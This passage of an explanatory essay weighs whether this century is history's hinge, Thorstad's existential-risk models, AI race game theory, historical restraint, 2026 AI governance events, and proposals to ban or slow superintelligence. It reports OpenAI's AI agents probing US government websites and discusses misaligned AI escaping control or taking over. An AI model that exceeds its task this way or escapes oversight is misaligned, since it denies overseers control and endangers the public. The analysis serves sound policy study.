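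The starting probability makes more difference than the evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, but raises 5% to 84%. Someone who thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that Ord's 5% was the right starting point, and otherwise used 1 in 10,000, would start at about 0.5%. They would then need evidence that multiplied the odds by only 22 to reach 10%.

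MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results elsewhere. The first human could have used it to conclude that there was a 50% chance that nobody stronger would ever live. It also gives very different answers depending on whether one starts counting at the first mammals or the first computers. Ord replied that he would use it only where an early event rules out later ones, which isn't true of strength.

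Ord also argued that MacAskill's method implies more than it can support. If humanity were going to die out next century, this century or the next could easily be the most influential. Someone who is nearly certain that neither century is the most influential must therefore be nearly certain that no extinction or lock-in is close, and counting centuries can't establish that. This objection is stronger than Ord's own 5% figure, which still depends on where the count starts.

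Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different problem. MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people "out of a truly astronomical number" who will ever live, so his version of the claim can be true only if humanity survives. Parfit and Ord, by contrast, mean that survival is in doubt. If we knew that an astronomical number of people would follow us, we would have no reason to try to prevent extinction.

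Dropping the assumption of survival makes it much more likely that this century is the most influential of those remaining. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that humanity lasts 10,000 centuries. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those remaining, so that case contributes 10% to the total chance. The long future adds less than 0.01%, because it gives this century only a 1 in 10,000 chance. Averaging the lengths of the two futures gives about 9,000 centuries and suggests a chance of 1 in 9,000, which is wrong because the chances should be averaged instead.

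Part of that 10% doesn't reflect any real chance to shape the future, because a century can be the most influential of those left simply by being the last, even if nobody could have prevented the end. MacAskill can also reply that most people who believe in the hinge think wise action would probably lead to a vast future, so they still need strong evidence that we are at the hinge and have that future ahead of us. But Mogensen's point still shows that we can't dismiss the hinge claim by citing a low prior unless we first assume that survival is likely.

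### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill thinks the best argument for the hinge claim comes from economic growth, and credits it to Hanson. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce about 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. That is implausible, so rapid growth can occupy only a small part of any long history. People are also more likely to come across a decisive invention when they are inventing quickly. Someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should therefore see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.

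However, 10,000 years contain 100 centuries, so each gets only 0.1% if the 10% is spread evenly. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that the argument gives no particular reason to think they are us. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces people's influence.

A fast transition would shorten the exceptional period. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom in about 7,800 years, compared with about 850 years at 20%. If AI fitted centuries of invention into a decade or two, the period might end within the lifetimes of today's schoolchildren. How well the growth argument supports the timing premise therefore depends on how sharply progress accelerates.

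MacAskill's later work is in tension with his early estimates. By 2025 he expected about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century. At most two later centuries could each remove as much, so this century would be among the three most decisive from now on. But it could be that decisive even if most people had no say in the result.

### What is it worth to remove a century's risk?

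Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high estimate of the risk this century can make reducing that risk less important for the distant future, although a very high risk would seem to make reducing it enormously important.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of centuries humanity survives is the sum of these chances, (1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20%, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4 centuries.

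Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Civilisation is then certain to survive this century, and the future after it is worth another 4 centuries, because the survivors face the same dangers as before. The total rises from 4 centuries to 5. With a risk of 2% per century, it would rise from 49 to 50. The gain is one century in both cases, because later dangers still limit how long civilisation is likely to last.

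One century of human life is still an enormous good, and Thorstad accepts that some work on these risks may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. He denies only that the work must have astronomical value. In his model, reducing this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Making later centuries more valuable adds less to the value of reducing risk than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, and the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing the risk for this century alone gains the equivalent of 5 present centuries. If the values grow as squares (1, 4, 9, 16), it gains 45. With a risk of only 0.2% per century, the same two gains would be 500 and about 500,000, even though the danger removed is much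 smaller.

The result is very different if the risk falls after the transition. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A civilisation that survives this century can expect another 9,999. The expected length of the future is 8,000 centuries with this century's risk and 10,000 without it, so removing that risk gains 2,000 centuries instead of one. The table uses Thorstad's formula to give the gain in other cases.

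| How long the 20% risk lasts | Gain if the later risk is 1% per century | Gain if it is 0.1% | Gain if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries | 200 centuries | 2,000 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 9 centuries | 83 centuries | 820 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 4 centuries | 28 centuries | 269 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 1 century | 1 century | 1 century |

Thorstad compares a civilisation at high risk to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Great effort to survive makes sense if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left. A high risk therefore makes protection astronomically valuable only if the danger is brief and the later risk is very low. A transition that ended within decades would meet the first condition.

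Several critics think Thorstad's models overstate later risk. A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, writing about a similar model, noted that a steady risk of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves a chance of about 10^−43 of surviving a million years. Using that figure practically means assuming that no advanced civilisation can last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't.

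This uncertainty matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Removing this century's risk then gains about 201 centuries on average. If the chance of lasting safety is 1%, it still gains about 21. A critic can bring the gain down to one century only by being almost certain that lasting safety will never come, and Thorstad's doubts about the usual arguments for safety don't amount to near certainty.

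### Would superintelligence bring lasting safety?

Thorstad leaves this question open because he thinks it raises too many other questions to settle in one paper. Bostrom gives the best-known reason for a hopeful answer. He argues that a single superintelligent system, or a government that controlled one, might be able to stop anyone on Earth from building a weapon that could end civilisation, and that this protection would last if the system or government could also make its control permanent.

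Superintelligence might also bring humanity sooner to technological maturity, when no civilisation-destroying technologies (the black balls in Bostrom's urn) would be left to discover. The danger from misaligned AI may be partly a one-off, since people who had built superintelligent systems that stayed under control could use them to detect and contain later systems that escaped it.

But surviving the arrival of AI would not be enough to secure a long future. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points of risk this century. If that danger disappeared and the others stayed as they are, a risk of about 7% per century would remain, and the expected future would be only 14 centuries long. Superintelligence would have to reduce the other risks too. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and AI would produce new technology faster, so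 it might increase those risks instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk, and considers greater international unity as an example. If a government that now represents 5% of the world's people came to represent everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. That would give it a stronger reason to act, but the argument that reducing existential risk has astronomical value may require the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000. AI could give governments excellent advice, but they would still need to be willing to follow it.

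The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that growing wealth could make civilisation safer, even if wisdom might not. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible society spends more on safety. In his model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. An AI boom could bring society to that decline sooner. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology, including safety technology. A device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And since everyone benefits when one country pays for safety, each country has a reason to let others pay.

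Settling space, as Parfit proposed, would protect people against asteroids, because two planets are very unlikely to suffer catastrophic impacts at about the same time. It would protect them much less against the larger risks. Thorstad remarks that a few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to defeat a machine that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements around other stars would have years of warning, but he expects those to take millennia. AI might bring them sooner.

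A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, thinks he underrates engineering. The commenter argues that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times less likely to fail, and that civilisation ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. The comparison is encouraging, but aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. Nobody would be left to study an extinction, so people would have to learn from near misses and smaller disasters.

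Superintelligence could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction far more than wisdom or wealth alone. But a system with enough control over the world to prevent every catastrophe could also preserve a tyranny, and a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. If several powers each kept their own superintelligence, it would be harder for anyone to impose a permanent regime, but the rivalry that leads to new weapons would continue. Whether superintelligence would end the time of perils therefore depends on who controls it.

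### Should people act now or save for later?

If later generations will have better opportunities to do good, people who care about the distant future might do more good by saving money for them. Money that earned 5% a year above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Even if its return exceeded the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of that economy would grow about sevenfold in that time.

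MacAskill adds that later generations should know better how to use the money. In 1600 an educated European might have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. We would want such a person to leave their charitable money to us instead of trying to improve the distant future. Even in 1970 nobody had worked out the idea of nuclear winter, and almost nothing practical could be done about misaligned AI. Our successors may find our ideas just as mistaken, in which case some of our best-intended efforts could be doing harm.

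Mogensen replies that the history doesn't settle whether to spend or save. Even if spending has become more effective over the centuries, saving may have too. The choice depends on which does more good today, and if both had improved equally, the trend would favour neither. He also finds the distinction between investing resources and using them directly unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but suggests that changing a society's values for the long term is direct use. Training AI safety researchers could count as either.

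In one of MacAskill's examples, we have a 60% chance of choosing the right project to fund, and our successors would have an 80% chance. If they will certainly have the same opportunity, we should leave the money to them. If the opportunity might close first, waiting is better only if the chance of it staying open is above 75%, since 75% of 80% is 60%. If the money also grows by 5% a year for five years and buys proportionately more good, that threshold falls to about 59%. Someone who thinks the transition is more likely than not to close the opportunity within five years should therefore spend the money now.

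Saving for a distant hinge is also risky, because the money may be lost or pass to people who don't share the donor's aims. English monasteries held land for centuries until Henry VIII took it in the 1530s. Thorstad points out that a high and constant risk of extinction would weaken the case for saving as well as for prevention, since later generations may never exist. People who expect such a risk have more reason to help those alive today.

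Few people are certain enough of any of these views to commit all their resources to one plan. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill wrote that even a 0.1% chance that this is the most influential time might justify substantial spending on the work that would then be most urgent. The debate would mainly affect how people divide their money between that work and saving.

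Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, and only then begin a "long reflection" on which future would be best. On his plan, people today would concentrate on preventing extinction and permanent tyranny, and leave the design of an ideal civilisation to successors who will probably understand the question better.

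## Can societies choose, or does competition decide for them?

Ord's plan assumes that humanity can decide to wait. The fifth premise of the threshold claim similarly assumes that people can affect which outcome occurs. If rivalry forces every company and state to build superintelligence as fast as it can, they will still make decisions, but those decisions may not change the result.

### The case that nobody chooses

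Vinge thought the competitive advantage of automation was so great that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He wrote in 1993 that a law against advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between racing ahead and holding back to work on safety. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each company.

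| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

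The result can change if the companies play repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round. Holding back is the better choice if the company expects more than one further round on average, which is the case when the chance of another round is always above 50%. AI companies do meet repeatedly, since they release new models every few months. But if one round could give the winner a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation would no longer deter companies from racing in that round.

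Even imperfect verification can help. Suppose that if A races, B has a probability q of noticing in time to race too, which would leave A with 2 points instead of 4. Racing then brings A 4 − 2q points on average, which is less than 3 if q is above one half. However, METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how fast one cooperative company was moving, and an unwilling rival would be much harder to check.

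A shared fear of losing control changes the game. Suppose both companies believe that any race, even by one of them, creates a danger that lowers each company's payoff by 2 points. Racing alone is now worth 2, being left behind −1, and racing together 0. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing too and −1 by holding back. The companies can therefore end up in a stable situation where both hold back or one where both race. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

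Vinge's frightened governments could remain stuck in the race, or escape it if they came to trust one another. Escape is possible only if they share the fear. If A thinks the danger lowers its payoff by only half a point, racing alone still gives A 3.5, and it will race whatever B does.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

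A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the teams choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

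If every team's capability is public, the danger depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. The second team could overtake by setting its safety level just over Δ below the leader's. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety to Δ/e, where e measures how much each team minds a rival winning. At that level, overtaking is no longer worth the extra risk. If e is 1 and Δ is 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

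The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, and in the first race it reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to zero. More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, but in the last row, where enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, teams are safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own.

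The teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are and can't make agreements, so this result is a weak argument for keeping assessments such as METR's secret. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and that coordination could let teams escape the race. An inspector could confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises, which is different from reporting that the rival is two months behind. The model also assumes that a team can remove all danger by giving up enough speed, which nobody has shown to be true of superintelligence.

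### Too early to know, too late to change

Even a society with no rivals might struggle to steer a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

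Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then fridges, air conditioners and spray cans around the world contained them. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to end it. They could still change course, although they did so late and at high cost.

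In a fast transition, people could learn a technology's effects only when it is too late to change course. Suppose people need four years to learn the main effects, and the economy takes ten years to become dependent on the technology. They then have six years to act on what they have learned. If AI sped up dependence tenfold but learning only twofold, the economy would be dependent after one year, but people wouldn't understand the effects until the second.

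Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to work without its AI systems. But the extra staff cost money, so a hospital under competitive pressure would be tempted to let them go.

### How people make AI seem inevitable

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how writers have argued that nothing can stop transformative AI. The argument usually starts with a trend. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the doubling of coal output. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

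Kurzweil generalised from computer chips to all technology. He accepts that each technology eventually stops improving quickly, but argues that a new one then replaces it and keeps the overall curve exponential. He has called the singularity our "destiny". Vinge also relied on technological trends at first, and added the argument from competition only in 1993. Fisher and Severini point out that this is a claim about human society, so knowing how computers work does not make someone an authority on it.

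Bostrom rejected extrapolating from curves and used surveys of experts instead. But in the more recent survey, only 31% of the people invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that belief in an approaching singularity shaped the answers, which were then treated as independent evidence for it. Sceptics have also trusted curves too much. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

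AI's progress since January 2025 has weakened some of the sceptical evidence that Fisher and Severini cite, such as the argument that systems trained on human behaviour could not do better than humans. But rapid progress does not make human-level AI inevitable. Fisher and Severini argue that if it becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In the game with shared fear, a company that is certain its rival will race should race too, which confirms the rival's pessimism.

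Changing that belief would not always be enough. In the original game, a company does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. People would then have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising racing.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and is not a fixed probability set by a roll of "grim cosmic dice". But he also treats some of the competition as given. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first.

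Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that it can show rivals how to behave responsibly, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that competing for the lead also pushes rivals to go faster, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

### What past restraint achieved

If Vinge is right, nobody will forgo a useful technology for long. There are some historical counterexamples, though none involved an advantage as large as the one people expect from superintelligence.

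In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976.

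Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work when they share a fear and expect others to pause too. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and the field was small and mostly publicly funded, with few companies competing to sell the results. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting avoided military rivalry, the hardest kind.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban the practice. However, cloning a person is dangerous for the child and offers little profit or military advantage, so in terms of the first game, there is hardly anything to gain from racing and restraint is easy.

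One person can break a norm that nearly everyone accepts. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment affected a few children, and other scientists could condemn it and carry on as before. If a single laboratory built an uncontrollable superintelligence, everyone else might be unable to carry on as before.

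Biological weapons are the closest comparison because they involve military competition. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required this. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and came into force in 1975. But the treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed infected meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

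The convention is therefore evidence for both answers. Signing a treaty did not stop a determined rival, and outsiders took well over a decade to find out. Yet the United States did not restart its offensive programme, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones. A state that expected superintelligence to decide every future conflict would find it much harder to rely on other weapons instead.

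### The choices of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help to create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Two sides need such knowledge if each would hold back but doubts that the other will.

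On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that competition had driven much of the progress and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

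Both companies did slow down at times. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

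Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days in comparable cases. The difference fits the first game, in which a company would accept much more restraint if its rivals had to as well. It could also reflect caution about an untested measure.

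These pauses are evidence that companies can sometimes give up time voluntarily. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up the lead, since they were short and the companies could end them at any time. The companies' actions deserve more weight than their essays, because postponing a new model requires some sacrifice, while calling for a law may require little if nobody expects it to pass.

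The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September leading companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and companies agreed that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. None of these steps limits how fast the companies may improve their models.

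President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI development. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", short for "superintelligence", his preferred term for AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", though with bad elements that need careful management. Because he sees so little danger in AI, he has little reason to stop competing to develop it.

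On 30 November the heads of several laboratories again asked for limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. The companies' interests are a good reason to examine the details of their proposals, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

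Congress and the president could control competition between American companies by binding all of them at once, so leaving them free to race is also a choice. Competition with China is harder to end, because no government has authority over both countries.

In September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release.

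After that meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi called for the countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The agreements could reduce the danger of misunderstandings, but neither country promised to develop AI more slowly.

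### Who is choosing?

For now, a few companies decide what to train, how carefully to test it and when to use it. The American and Chinese governments could overrule the companies within their borders. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some influence, because a single Dutch company makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Most other governments can do little beyond regulating the AI that people use in their own countries.

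The threshold claim requires that human decisions settle the future, so it could be true even if only five executives made those decisions. But that would not be a choice by civilisation. A principle of Roman law holds that what concerns everyone needs everyone's approval, and few things would concern everyone more than whether to build machines that might replace or rule us.

The companies' incentives are also a practical reason not to leave the choice to them. Their owners and staff would gain far more than most people if superintelligence went well, but would lose no more than anyone else if it killed everyone, so they may accept a risk that most people would refuse. Customers have not consented to that risk merely by using AI, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still oppose building superintelligence.

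Societies have rarely asked everyone before taking a great risk. A few officials and scientists, for example, decided in secret to build the atomic bomb. Voters also elect governments to make difficult decisions for them, as Americans did when they elected Trump. But an election covers hundreds of issues, and Americans cannot vote away the rights of people in other countries.

Polls suggest that Americans favour more caution, although the answers depend on how the question is framed. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 69% of respondents supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". But YouGov had first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared profound risks, and it gave no opposing argument.

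In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% of Americans wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. "Until proven safe" is an easy condition to accept, because the question left out what would count as proof and how long it might take.

In a Gallup poll from the same year, 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Yet 79% of respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many evidently want both safety rules and an American lead, so giving the public the final say would not by itself end the race with China.

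## Which courses of action are proposed, and what speaks for each?

Every proposal for handling the transition would mean giving up something that many people want, such as years of medical progress, a national lead, or some safety. Supporters of different proposals disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, how long governments can keep an agreement, and whose lives should count.

### Forbid it for now

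In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing it. The ban would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

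Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that also covers large computing facilities and research into better algorithms. Even they don't want to forgo superintelligence forever. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that they seem to favour building it after a very long delay, with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep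 using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough on their own, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then do it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. They think governments could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them and rely partly on whistleblowers. Deciding which research to forbid may be harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier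 AI Research* (2026) examines how countries could check such a ban but leaves that question open.

The best argument for stopping early is that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous. If governments wait for clear evidence, someone may train a dangerous model first. Governments would then have to control everyone able to run it, which is much more intrusive than controlling the few who can train one.

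The ban's main weakness is that it might have to last for decades among governments that don't trust each other. If a secret project seemed close to success, leaders would have to choose between relying on the treaty and trying to build superintelligence first. It is also unclear what would end the ban. Researchers' estimates of the risk range from under 1% to 50%, so they may not reach a consensus for a very long time, and Bostrom warns that a temporary moratorium could become permanent.

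Governments that track chips and researchers would also gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is fifty years away, people would live under surveillance for decades and gain little protection from it.

### Slow it down and use the time

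The AI Futures Project shares the fear of losing control but doubts that a complete halt would last. In July 2026 it published a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A", in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes most of the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* fills in the initial halt:

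1. In the late 2020s an American president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it.
2. Both countries declare their chips and stop training new models. Most of the chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through sales records. The governments then move the chips to data centres that each side can audit.
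3. In the early 2030s companies resume training, under a ceiling on ability that rises at the same rate in both countries. They must publish their algorithms but not the finished models.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside sealed data centres.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure of the systems' aims, governments give AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. People still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes later that year in the scenario, though the AI systems could wait much longer.

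Life during this slowdown would still change faster than ever before. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036 or 2037. Everyone else would live on a "citizens' dividend" from the proceeds.

The plan's best argument is that alignment research goes better when researchers have capable AI to study and to help them. A pause before anyone had invented today's kind of AI might have produced safety methods that didn't work on it. A long halt could also break down. The first START treaty and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before lapsing, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to fall apart within three years. Alexander reports that inspectors would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project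 using the rest would need more than a decade to catch up, so an agreement that had achieved nothing after fifty years would probably fail.

The choice between Plan A and a complete halt depends largely on how long a treaty would hold. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the planners as saying that people should prefer the halt if they expect a stable agreement and doubt that stronger AI would improve safety much.

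Tom Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that it builds up computing power that would speed up the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. Computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 14 hours if it broke down in 2040.

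The planners propose building each country's new data centres where its rival can easily attack them: America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own machines to stop the other from seizing them. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with this. If the United States cheated, China could either enforce the deal, which would destroy both countries' data centres and much of their automated industry, or join the race and keep them, and even a few days of hesitation would be too long. He leans towards halting the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly, because countries could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

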